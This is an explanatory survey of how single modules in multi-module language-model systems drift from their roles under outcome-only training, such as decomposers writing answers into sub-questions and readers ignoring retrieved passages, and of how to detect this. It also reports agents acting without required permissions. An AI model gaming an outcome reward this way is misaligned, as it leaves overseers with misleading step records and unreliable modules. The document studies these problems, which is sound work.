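# Shortcuts by single modules in multi-module language model systems, and how to detect them

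## Why a correct final answer does not show that each module did its job

A compound system divides a task among several modules, at least one of which is a language model. A module is a component with its own inputs and outputs, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or a language model with a particular instruction. The designer gives each module a role, which covers both the work it must do and the work it must leave to other modules. A module takes a shortcut when it departs from its role, for example by answering a question from memory when its job was to answer from documents. The system may still get as many questions right as before, or more. Developers mostly judge such systems by an end-to-end score, such as the share of correct answers, which measures only the final output. A system can therefore score well even when some of its modules have stopped doing their jobs.

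Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) coined the term "compound AI system" in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* for systems that combine several interacting components, including repeated calls to a model, retrievers and outside tools. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of ways to tune such systems, treats "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" as overlapping names. In *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) write a compound system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. Roles are part of D and exist only in the instructions and the connections between components. A general-purpose language model can usually do several of the system's jobs besides its own.

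### Why designers divide the work

A common kind of compound system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it fetches documents to help answer a question. A simple RAG pipeline has three modules. A query writer turns the user's question into a search query. A retriever compares the query with short passages from a collection of documents, called a corpus, and returns the closest matches. A language model, called the reader, answers the question from those passages.

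The reader could often answer without any passages, because language models store many facts in their weights. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) called this store parametric memory in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced RAG. Parametric memory is hard to change. According to *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), retrieval makes facts easy to refresh but adds delay and storage, while revising facts held in parameters requires retraining or rebuilding the memory. With retrieval, a company that changes its refund policy can edit one document in a corpus. Zaharia and colleagues point out that retrieval also allows access controls, so the system can restrict its answers to files that a particular user may see.

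Cost is another reason to divide a task. A multi-hop question is one whose answer needs several facts in a chain. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, use the example of the population of the country where Mount Everest is located. A module called a decomposer splits this into two sub-questions, asking first for the country and then for that country's population. Another module, the solver, answers them. A small, cheap model may be good enough for that, and sub-questions that do not depend on one another can go to several solvers at once. Dividing the task also leaves a record, so an auditor can check each sub-question and its answer, or open the passage that the reader used.

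All of these benefits depend on the modules keeping to their roles. If the reader answers from memory, editing the corpus changes nothing.

### What the reward leaves open

Developers can improve a compound system by reinforcement learning. The system attempts many questions, a reward scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that behaviour followed by a high reward becomes more likely. In outcome-only training the reward depends only on the final output. Let x be the question, z the whole set of outputs that the modules pass to one another along the way, and y the final answer. The usual reward is

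R(x, y) = 1 if y is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The reward R(x, y) depends only on the question x and the final answer y. Two runs that give the same answer to the same question therefore earn the same reward, however much their intermediate outputs z differ. Training maximises the average of R, which contains no term for whether a module did its assigned job.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this outcome reward with a process reward, which adds up separate scores for the intermediate steps. But scoring modules separately does not necessarily show that each one did its job. *Optimas* (2025), a method for tuning compound systems, learns a local reward for each component but aligns it with the global reward for the whole system, so a module that helps the final answer by going outside its role could still earn a high local reward.

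Suppose a RAG system faces 100 questions. The retriever finds the right passage for 80 of them, and the reader's parametric memory also holds the right answer to 80. The reader scores 80 whether it uses only the passages or only its memory, so the score doesn't show which it used. Now suppose 30 of the 100 facts change, spread evenly over the questions, and the operator updates the corpus. The retriever still finds the right passage for 80 questions, so a reader that uses the passages still scores 80. A reader that uses its memory scores 56, because 30% of its 80 correct answers, or 24, are now out of date.

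| Reader (invented figures) | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the passages | 80 | 80 |
| Uses only memory | 80 | 56 |
| Uses the right passage if there is one, otherwise memory | 96 | about 91 |

The reader in the last row falls back on memory when retrieval fails. If memory is right equally often whether or not retrieval succeeds, this reader correctly answers 16 of the 20 questions that the retriever missed, and it outscores the strict reader both before and after the update. Outcome-only training would favour this mix of retrieval and memory, and a user who only wants answers might too. However, about 20 answers have no passage behind them, and roughly 9 of those are wrong after the update. A strict reader could instead have reported that it found no support. The row also assumes that the reader can recognise a bad passage, which a real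 reader will do imperfectly.

Lewis and colleagues tested a real version of the update. They listed 82 public offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each office, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the matching copy, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong copy, the figures fell to 12% and 4%. A designer of a RAG system wants answers to follow the corpus this closely. Yet on Natural Questions, a standard test set, the same system also answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of those answers probably came from the model's memory, and others from partial clues in the documents. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text from a passage. Whether a module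 breaks its role by using memory therefore depends on the role the designer assigned to it.

### Role violations and ordinary errors

A module makes an ordinary error when it performs its assigned job incorrectly, such as when a retriever returns the wrong passage or a reader misreads a date. A role violation occurs when a module does something other than its assigned job, whether or not the final answer is right. For example, a reader that correctly names a president from memory without reading the passage has violated its role but made no factual mistake.

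Methods for finding faults in compound systems are mostly built around errors. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "decisive error" as a mistake by one agent at one step in a failed run that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. By this definition, a successful run contains no decisive errors, even if a module violated its role. The paper's data set contains only logs of failures, from 127 systems, and even on these the best automatic method identified the responsible agent in only 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. A developer who examines only failed runs will miss every role violation that ended in a correct answer.

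Tests of single agents suggest that agents can often reach the right outcome without following the required procedure. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 they broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission they needed. This share rose from 11% on light cases to 45% on hard ones. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and found it in about 27% of the successes of OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). These benchmarks check rules of conduct, not the division of labour between modules, so the rates do not apply to compound systems. They do show how far outcome scores and procedure scores can diverge.

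In compound systems, role violations tend to follow one of three patterns:

- A module does a later module's work. In the Everest example, a decomposer that writes "What is the population of Nepal?" has already answered the first sub-question itself. When a module passes the answer, or a decisive part of it, to a module that was meant to work it out, the result is answer leakage.
- A module ignores what an earlier module supplied, as when a reader answers from memory and leaves the passages unused.
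- A module merely relays what it received, for instance a reviewer that returns every draft unchanged.

Leakage and relaying often occur together, since a solver that finds the answer in its sub-question only needs to copy it. A shared reward does little to discourage relaying. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that when a reasoning agent and an answering agent share a final reward, both receive the same learning signal, even if one of them contributes little or does harm.

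Cao and colleagues call it role drift when a module increasingly violates its role during end-to-end training while the score holds or rises. They measured it in a decomposer that leaked answers and in a reader that relied on memory.

### Underspecification, shortcut learning and reward hacking

Machine learning researchers have described similar problems in single models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. Arbitrary details such as the random seed can then determine which model it returns, and the models may behave very differently in use. The two readers that both scored 80 are an example. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal these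 hidden differences, and updating the corpus is one such test.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by position, because the stars in the training images always appeared in the same two corners. The network did well on test images with the same layout, but could only guess when the shapes were moved. A reader module that relies on memory fails in a similar way when facts change. The cause is different, though, as Cao and colleagues note that their shortcuts come from the structure of several modules, not from accidental correlations in the data. A leaking decomposer may keep producing correct answers on new questions, but the designer loses the efficient, parallel and auditable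 division of work.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training. The pair is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In one example, a robot cleans a house where all three rooms matter equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

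Under this definition, a role violation counts as hacking only if it scores higher than following the role, as leakage does when the solver is too weak to answer sub-questions that don't leak the answer. If a reader that follows its role and one that violates it both score 80, the system is underspecified, and training does not favor either one. The designer's true objective must also include the role, because someone who cares only about correct answers on today's questions loses nothing when a module violates it.

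### Why a verifier of final answers does not remove the problem

Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, called a verifier, compares the response with a known solution or runs tests on its code. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies what goes wrong when the verifier accepts incorrect responses. Better verifiers would reduce that problem but not role violations, because the answer from memory and the leaked answer are correct. Even a perfect verifier computes R(x, y), which does not depend on z.

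The same limit applies to single models. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a small model trained on final answers in mathematics. Some of its solutions jumped from confused working straight to the correct result. When the team made the model answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63% of the problems where the solution was flawed in other ways but still reached the correct answer. They take this as a sign that the model partly recalled answers from its earlier training, and argue that rewarding correct answers reinforces recall as much as derivation.

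In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a model had to say whether an access policy allows or blocks a request and cite the features that decide it, which a program can compute without error. A verifier that checked only the decision rated the worse of two explanations higher with probability 0.504, which is about chance. Training with this verifier lowered the quality of the explanations only from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error, because nearly every attempt already had the right decision and 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal. So a reward that ignores the process does not by itself lead a model to stop doing its job. It does so when neglecting the job makes a correct answer more likely, which happens whenever a compound system places a strong module in front of a weak one.

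## A question decomposer that writes answers into its sub-questions

Cao and colleagues built a system with a strong decomposer and a weak solver to see how outcome-only training would affect it. The decomposer is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters, and the solver is a model from the same family with 0.5 billion. The decomposer receives a multi-hop question and passages containing the facts needed to answer it, then writes two to four sub-questions. The solver answers these in order and returns the final answer.

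The decomposer is instructed not to write answers from the passages into its sub-questions. When a sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the decomposer must use a reference such as "#1", which stands for the solver's answer to sub-question 1. To check whether the decomposer follows these instructions, the team measured the insertion rate, the share of sub-questions that contain a gold entity (a name from the correct answers).

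The questions come from MuSiQue, a data set of multi-hop questions made by chaining simple ones. The team trained the system for ten passes through the training questions, with three random seeds, and evaluated it on 200 other questions. They trained one version with only a reward for a correct final answer. For the other, they added Role Anchor, a penalty for changes in how the role instructions affect the decomposer's output.

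| Average of three seeds | Before training | Outcome-only training | Training with Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.240 | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Insertion rate | about 0.14 | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Accuracy with all passages removed | not given | 0.050 | 0.080 |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by 0.310, from 48 to 110 correct answers out of 200. Over the same period, the insertion rate rose from 0.14 to about 0.60. Most of this increase came in a single epoch after epoch 4, when the rate tripled. In every seed, the final rate was two to five times the initial rate. With Role Anchor, the rate stayed at 0.14, but accuracy rose by only 0.057.

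The explicit prohibition had some effect before training. The untrained model inserted gold entities in 13% of its sub-questions under the role instructions, which included the prohibition, and in 21% under neutral instructions, which left it out. After outcome-only training, the decomposer inserted them almost three times as often as the untrained model had under neutral instructions, even though its own instructions still included the prohibition.

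### Why leaking raises the reward

One question in the paper asks which other county borders the county that contains Imperial. A decomposer that only split up the question would ask which county Imperial is in, and then which other county borders #1, the answer to the first step. The decomposer instead wrote three sub-questions: where Imperial, Texas is, which counties lie near Pecos County, Texas, and which other county shares a border with Pecos County. Pecos County is the answer to the first step, and the decomposer took it from the passages before the solver had answered anything. The final answer, Crockett County, does not appear in any of the sub-questions.

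After this leak, the solver's answer to the first sub-question no longer matters. If the decomposer had written "#1" instead, a wrong county from the solver would have carried over into the next step and probably made the final answer wrong.

A small calculation shows when this pays. Take a question with two steps. Let p₁ and p₂ be the solver's chances of getting each step right, q the decomposer's chance of finding the answer that it leaks, and c the chance that the solver copies an answer placed in front of it. The probability of a correct final answer is then

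- p₁ × p₂ if the decomposer leaks nothing,
- q × p₂ if it leaks the intermediate answer,
- q × c if it leaks the final answer.

With invented values of 0.5 for p₁ and p₂, 0.8 for q and 0.95 for c, these come to 0.25, 0.40 and 0.76. Leaking the intermediate answer helps whenever q is greater than p₁, meaning the decomposer reads the passages better than the solver does. A 7-billion-parameter model will usually read better than one with 0.5 billion.

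For each question, the system makes four attempts, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the four. If one attempt leaks and succeeds while the other three fail, the average is 0.25 and the leaking attempt's reward is 0.75 above it. The algorithm therefore makes sub-questions like those in the leaking attempt more likely. The untrained model already leaked occasionally, so the algorithm had leaking attempts to reinforce.

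This way of learning may also explain the sudden jump. In the simplest model, each attempt either leaks or does not. If p is the share of attempts that leak and Δ is the extra chance of success from leaking, the average push towards more leaking is proportional to p(1 − p)Δ. The push is about twice as strong at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.14, so leakage grows slowly at first and then fast. Cao and colleagues give a similar but informal account, in which the system rapidly comes to rely on the shortcut once training has found it.

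The leaked answers came from the passages, and hardly ever from the decomposer's memory. Removing all the passages reduced accuracy to 0.050 for the unconstrained system (10 correct answers) and 0.080 for the constrained one (16 correct answers), a difference too small to mean much. Both systems therefore need the passages, and this test cannot distinguish a decomposer that leaks answers from one that doesn't. The result does suggest that a system with a leaking decomposer still relies on its documents, even though its modules no longer divide the work as intended. If someone corrects a passage, the decomposer will probably pass on the corrected fact.

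### How much of the gain was a shortcut

Cao and colleagues report that 86% ± 19% of the accuracy gain is lost when Role Anchor holds the decomposer to its role. The average gains in the same paper, 0.310 without the constraint and 0.057 with it, give a loss of about 82%. The two figures are compatible, because the average of three ratios usually differs from the ratio of two averages. For example, three seeds might gain 0.20, 0.33 and 0.40 without the constraint, and 0.00, 0.05 and 0.12 with it. These gains match the reported averages, but the lost shares are 100%, 85% and 70%, which average 85%. Averaging the ratios weights every seed equally, however small its gain, so 82% is probably the safer summary.

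Neither figure is precise. The constrained system's gain of 0.057 is about 11 questions out of 200. A single accuracy score near 0.3 on 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.03, or 6 questions, so the true gain could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large as reported.

The lost accuracy, which the paper treats as a diagnostic of how much improvement depended on violating the role, may also reflect effects of the constraint other than stopping leaks. Role Anchor penalises any change in how the role instructions shift the decomposer's choice of words. Some of these changes could be legitimate, such as a habit of writing shorter sub-questions that a very small solver can follow.

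The paper's comparison of constraint strengths gives some reason to suspect this. Accuracy was lower at middling strengths than at the greatest strength, even though more leakage remained at the middling ones. If leakage alone determined accuracy, the score should have fallen as leakage fell. The main comparison also used the greatest strength, but the score there was 0.297, compared with 0.35 in this set of runs. With the same starting point and unconstrained score, 0.35 would put the lost share at about 65%. Cao and colleagues suggest that a strong constraint forces the decomposer to find a legitimate strategy. If so, the decomposer could have improved legitimately in the other runs too, but didn't.

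The comparison could also underestimate the effect of leaks. The constrained decomposer still inserted gold entities in 14% of its sub-questions, so some of its correct answers may also depend on leaks. A more direct estimate would keep the unconstrained decomposer's sub-questions, replace each leaked entity with the proper reference, and run the same solver again. The drop in accuracy would measure the leaks' contribution.

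Research on decomposition without leaks shows roughly how much gain to expect from honest decomposition. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, gave nine language models human-checked decompositions. On MuSiQue, answering one sub-question at a time raised accuracy by 0.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, but lowered it by 1.4 to 7.8 points for three stronger commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A gain of 5.7 points from honest decomposition falls within the first range, although those models were far larger than the 0.5-billion-parameter solver and had to answer from memory, without passages.

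Decomposition without answers helped more in mathematics. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a "roadmap" of intermediate goals for each of 354 problems. One model with 8 billion parameters solved 96 problems without help, 123 with the roadmap, and 140 when it also received the answer to every intermediate goal. The roadmap alone therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. This suggests that the 86% figure is best read as a result about one very weak solver under one constraint. With a more capable solver, a decomposer might be able to improve much more without writing answers into its sub-questions.

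### When a filled-in entity breaks the role

The insertion rate of 0.596 mixes two kinds of leak. The paper defines the rate by the "gold-answer entity", which sounds like the final answer, but its Imperial example counts Pecos County, an intermediate answer. A solver given the final answer only has to copy it, whereas one given Pecos County still has to find the neighbouring county.

The average also doesn't show how complete the leakage was. The first sub-question in a chain has no earlier answer to contain, so if only intermediate answers leak, the rate cannot exceed one half for chains of two sub-questions or two thirds for chains of three. A rate of 0.596 would then mean that the decomposer filled in nearly every reference it could in chains of three. Alternatively, some sub-questions may also have contained final answers. Counting the two kinds of leak separately would show which happened.

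The measure misses some role violations. A decomposer that reads the wrong county in the passages and writes it into a sub-question is also doing the solver's job, but the wrong name is not a gold entity. The measure could also count harmless cases, since a gold entity may already occur in the user's question. *SteerSearch* (2026), a paper on multi-step search systems, allows for this with a rubric that checks for the correct answer, or a recognisable alias, only if the original question did not already contain it.

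Several systems also put intermediate answers into sub-questions on purpose. In *ComposeRAG* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one module writes sub-questions with placeholders, and a second module fills these in with answers from earlier steps. In one example, the user asks which of two musicians, Dappy or Tobias Sammet, is German. Earlier steps find that Dappy is English and Sammet is German. The last sub-question states both facts, so it gives away the answer even though no module has done anything outside its role.

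*Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) gives a practical reason for writing intermediate answers into sub-questions. A search may miss the relevant passages if the sub-question doesn't name the intermediate entity. The paper's system therefore writes such sub-questions one at a time, naming the entity once it has the previous answer. The rubric in *SteerSearch* goes further and rejects any sub-question with an unfilled placeholder or a phrase such as "that person". It would probably reject the sub-question about #1 that Cao and colleagues' role instructions give as a good example. Both sets of rules forbid giving away the final answer, but the *SteerSearch* rubric requires sub-questions to include the intermediate answers they depend on, while Cao and colleagues' instructions forbid it.

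It matters which module worked out the entity. In the experiment with the weak solver, the decomposer writes all its sub-questions before the solver begins, so the decomposer must have produced any intermediate answer in them. If the solver had answered the first sub-question correctly, #1 would have become Pecos County anyway, and the solver would have seen almost the same text in the next step. The leak changes the outcome only when the solver would have got the first step wrong. In those cases the user gets a correct answer, but the record is misleading because an auditor would find a wrong answer to sub-question 1, a correct final answer, and no indication of where Pecos County came from.

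Cao and colleagues say leakage destroys two benefits, auditing and the ability to run sub-questions in parallel. The second argument is weaker for chained questions. Filling in the entity makes a chain easier to run in parallel, because a sub-question that names Pecos County can start at once, whereas one that contains #1 has to wait for the first answer. Running in parallel is less useful, though, when the decomposer has already done part of the work. A leaked intermediate entity does the most harm to a designer who needs a trustworthy record of each step or wants to know whether the solver can do its job.

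### Leakage by other decomposers

Leakage can occur without training on a shared reward. The roadmaps that Wang and colleagues used were generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking and filtered for leaks. Even so, in 16 of the 354 problems, the answer to an intermediate goal was equivalent to the final answer. Comparing the text alone would have found only 10 of these. A program that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal found the other six.

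The problem was much worse when the team tried to repair roadmaps that human raters had judged incomplete. All 47 regenerated roadmaps contained the final answer, because the procedure added a last goal that amounted to stating the result. The tested model then solved 44 of the 47 problems in at least one of eight attempts, with or without help. With repaired roadmaps that passed a check for leaks, it solved 17 of 45. Without any help, it solved 10 of the 47 and 7 of the 45, so unaided solutions explain little of the gap. Copying from the list of answers cannot explain most of the rest, since the model solved 31 of the 47 problems from the wording of the leaky roadmaps, before it saw that list. Either the wording revealed too much or the unscreened roadmaps were better.

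The team then defined a leak-free roadmap more strictly. No intermediate answer may be equivalent to the final answer or a trivial rewriting of it, such as a change of units, and no intermediate goal may leave only a final formatting step. A program can check the first of these three conditions, but the other two need human judgement or better tools. Pecos County would pass all three, because finding a neighbouring county still takes real work. The definition protects the last step of the reasoning, whereas the insertion rate is meant to protect every step.

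Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, measured leakage in a way that does not depend on names. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to rewrite questions, mostly in mathematics, as explicit steps for fixed solvers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their measure uses perplexity (PPL), a number that is high when a language model finds a piece of text hard to predict. With x as the original question, x′ as the rewritten one and y* as the correct answer, they count a leak when

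PPL(y* given x) / PPL(y* given x′) > 5.

A rewriting counts as a leak if it makes the correct answer more than five times easier to predict on this scale. The measure caught paraphrased answers that a search for the exact text would have missed. It also doesn't flag answers that were obvious from the start. Rewriting "What is 1+1?", for example, gave a ratio of only 1.17. However, the measure might flag a very good honest decomposition, because that also makes the answer easier to predict.

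Leaking ultimately hurt this system's accuracy. Without a penalty for leaks, accuracy on validation questions rose early in training and then declined. With the smallest solver, final accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of school-level mathematics problems, was 59.4% without the penalty and 61.6% with it. The result probably differs from that of the MuSiQue experiment because the rewriting model here has no passages to read. It must work out the answer itself, and a wrong leaked answer can mislead a solver that might otherwise have succeeded. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often leaks occurred, so the size of the effect is hard to compare.

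The form of the reward also seems to matter. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a decomposer with 7 billion parameters on mathematics. They rewarded it if its output had the right format and a solver of the same size solved the problem in at least one of several attempts. Its sub-questions were short and vague, about two per problem and 50 to 60 tokens (words or parts of words) in total. None contained phrases such as "Answer:" or "Answer is". That check is weak, since the sub-questions about Pecos County would also pass it, but sub-questions this short leave little room for a worked solution.

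The team then removed the format requirement and rewarded success on single attempts. In the example they print, the problem was to find how many pupils in a class of 50 belong to two clubs at once, and the decomposer's "sub-question" became a complete solution that ended with the answer, 5. Rewarding every attempt encourages this because the decomposer does better by making sure of the result, whereas a vague hint is often enough when one success in several attempts earns the full reward. A single example cannot show how common such solutions were, but the decomposer and solver started as the same model, so a decomposer can take over the solver's work even without a large gap in ability. Across four test sets, the solver found a correct answer within several attempts on 35.3% of problems with the decomposer trained this way, compared with 38.2% with the original design.

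## A reader that answers from memory instead of the retrieved passages

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the reader answers from memory in a second system, which uses Wikipedia to answer yes/no questions. Like a simple RAG pipeline, it has a query writer, a retriever and a reader. The retriever finds passages that share terms with the search query. The query writer and the reader are both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters. The team trained these two modules and kept the retriever fixed.

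The reader's instructions are to answer if the passages clearly support an answer, to say so if they do not, and not to use outside knowledge that conflicts with the passages. The team first fine-tuned the system on example answers, then trained it by reinforcement learning for ten passes through the questions, with three random seeds. As with the decomposer, they compared outcome-only training with training that included Role Anchor. They tested the system on 176 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles.

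To see whether the reader used its passages, the team replaced them in two ways. The evidence-swap test replaces a passage with one that implies the opposite answer. For example, one question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, and the original passages place both in California, so the answer is yes. The swapped version places Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that uses the passages should answer no, while one that relies on memory will still answer yes. Evidence-following accuracy is the share of swapped questions on which the reader gives the new answer. The random-passage test replaces the passages with unrelated text. A reader that answers only from its passages should then decline to answer, so low accuracy is the desired result.

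| | Untrained model | Outcome-only training | Training with Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | not given | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Evidence-following accuracy | 0.659 | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Random-passage accuracy | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.030 |

The figures for the trained systems are averages of three seeds. With outcome-only training, the reader answered about 12 more of the 176 questions correctly than with Role Anchor, but it followed the swapped evidence on about 49 fewer. Its evidence-following accuracy was 0.86 when reinforcement learning began and then fell steadily, whereas the decomposer's leakage jumped within a single epoch. The final accuracy is 0.54 in the paper's text but 0.589 in its table. Chance is about 0.506 (89 of 176), which is probably the score for always giving the more common answer.

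The loss of evidence-following is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. A single accuracy score near 0.4 on 176 questions has a standard error of about 0.04, or 6 to 7 questions, so a difference of 12 questions is not large. In the paper's comparison of constraint strengths, accuracy was instead lower without a constraint. The unconstrained reader had an accuracy of 0.34 and an evidence-following accuracy of 0.75, while the reader with the weakest constraint scored 0.41 and 0.90.

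### How far the reader ignored its passages

Cao and colleagues' results are less extreme than their claim that a drifted reader makes the retrieval pipeline "functionally irrelevant". Their drifted reader's accuracy fell from 0.447 to 0.187 when it received unrelated passages, whereas a reader that ignored its passages completely would be equally accurate with any passages.

The evidence-swap score is also easy to misread, because chance is not the lowest possible score. On a swapped question, a correct memory gives the wrong answer. Suppose the reader follows the passage on a share f of the questions and otherwise answers from a memory that is right with probability a. If it never declines, its evidence-following accuracy is

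f + (1 − f)(1 − a).

A reader with perfect memory that never used the passages would score 0. The reader trained only on outcomes scored 0.589, which means it followed the passage on about 18% of the questions if its memory was no better than guessing, or about 41% if its memory was right 70% of the time. The same calculation gives 74% and 81% for the reader trained with Role Anchor. Outcome-only training therefore greatly reduced the reader's use of its passages but did not eliminate it.

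The random-passage test is weaker evidence of memory use because it cannot separate a remembered fact from a guess. Guesses on yes/no questions are right half the time, so a reader could reach an accuracy of 0.187 by guessing on 37% of the questions and declining the rest, or 0.030 by guessing on 6%. The test mainly measures whether a reader will answer without support from the passages. Asking the same questions without any passages, and checking whether the reader gives the same answers, would help to distinguish memory from guessing.

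The untrained model already scored 0.205 on the random-passage test, slightly more than the reader did after outcome-only training. On the evidence-swap test, it scored 0.659 with the role instructions and 0.580 with neutral ones. The initial fine-tuning must have raised the evidence-swap score to 0.86, and outcome-only training then lowered it to roughly the untrained model's score with neutral instructions. So the reader seems to have lost a behavior it had only recently learned in fine-tuning.

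The wording of the swapped passage also affects how often the reader follows it. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave language models false facts either as a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball," or as a short passage that added supporting details, such as Messi's selection by a professional basketball team. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Cao and colleagues used as a reader, followed the single sentence 22% of the time and the longer passage 88% of the time. Two other instruction-tuned models followed the sentence 26% and 37% of the time and the passage 95% and 99% of the time.

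The swapped passage about Mount Diablo is as terse as the one-sentence passage about Messi. If the others were similar, fuller wording might have raised every evidence-following score in the table. The gap between the two trained readers is more reliable than either score because both received the same passages. But outcome-only training may have made the reader less likely to follow bare statements in particular. A second set of swapped passages with fuller wording would test that.

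Yes/no answers have the advantage that a program can score them. Developers often use another language model to judge longer answers. *Task Matters* (2025), a study of conflicts between passages and memory, warns that what these judges remember can bias them. Such a judge might mark a reader wrong for correctly following a swapped passage.

### Why an unreliable retriever favours memory

Cao and colleagues attribute the change to the quality of the retriever. The retrieved passages are sometimes wrong, so answering from memory is often the safer way for the reader to earn the reward.

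Refusals probably add to this pressure because they earn no reward, even when the reader follows its instructions by saying that it found no support. A guess on a yes/no question earns the reward half the time. Suppose the retriever finds a useful passage for 40% of the questions and memory is right for 60%. A reader that declines whenever the passages are unhelpful earns an average reward of 0.40. One that guesses in those cases earns 0.70, and one that falls back on memory earns 0.76.

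A reader that always answered yes, or always answered no, would get about half of the 176 questions right. Both trained readers scored below that, most likely because they often declined to answer. Training on the final answer could therefore have raised the score further just by teaching the reader never to decline.

The reader also stopped following passages that did contain an answer, which refusals alone do not explain. A reader that could recognise bad passages would do best by using memory only for those. But a misleading passage can look just like a useful one. If the reader cannot distinguish them, answering from memory works better whenever memory is right more often than the relevant-looking passages are. The reader then learns to favour its memory over any passage that contradicts it, including the swapped passages.

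Results from a larger model support this account. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) includes a comparison in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct underwent ordinary reinforcement learning on the final answer. Half of its training passages were correct and half contained false statements. One test paired false passages with questions that the model could answer without any passage. On three sets of these questions, the model gave the true answer to 32%, 20% and 29% before this training and to 58%, 47% and 63% after it. Its accuracy with correct passages also rose, for example from 66% to 78% on one set. The model had learned to resist false passages without losing its ability to use correct ones. The paper treats this as progress, though not enough, but under the evidence-swap test the same change would count as a loss of evidence-following.

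### Training on questions the model can already answer

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of its passages even if no training passage is false. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on common datasets of instructions and answers. During fine-tuning, they gave each model passages that contradicted well-known facts and checked whether its answers matched the passages or the facts. Llama 2 7B followed the passage 30% of the time at first and 60% early in fine-tuning, but the rate then fell to about 35%. Its scores on standard benchmarks, including a reading comprehension test, kept rising long after the decline began.

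The team tested several simple explanations for the decline. To check whether the model had memorised related facts during fine-tuning, they removed all examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested it on false passages about capitals. The decline still occurred. It also occurred when they kept only the examples that came with a passage, about 30% of one collection, and when they told the model to prioritise the passage over its own knowledge.

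In their explanation, some training passages supply information that the model lacks, and others repeat what it already knows. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on examples with new information. These errors dominate the changes to its weights, so the model learns to read the passage. As those errors shrink, examples with familiar information gain influence. The model can improve on these by relying on memory, so it uses the passages less. Goyal and colleagues derived this sequence mathematically for a simplified one-layer model.

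*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) argues, based on their finding, that if answers the model already knows strengthen its reliance on memory, training should use passages that contradict its memory. The paper does this with ConFiQA, a set of questions whose passages contain deliberately false facts, and adds a filter for irrelevant statements and a detector for conflicts. Llama 3.1 8B then gave the passage's answer to 92% of ConFiQA's simplest questions, up from 49%. On a version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test not used in training, the rate rose only from 46% to 53%. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that training on false passages helped mainly on material similar to the training data.

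Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained with passages rely more on the text they receive and less on memory than models trained without passages. This can be consistent with the decline that Goyal and colleagues observed, because a model trained with passages could use them more than a model trained without any, but less than it did halfway through its own training.

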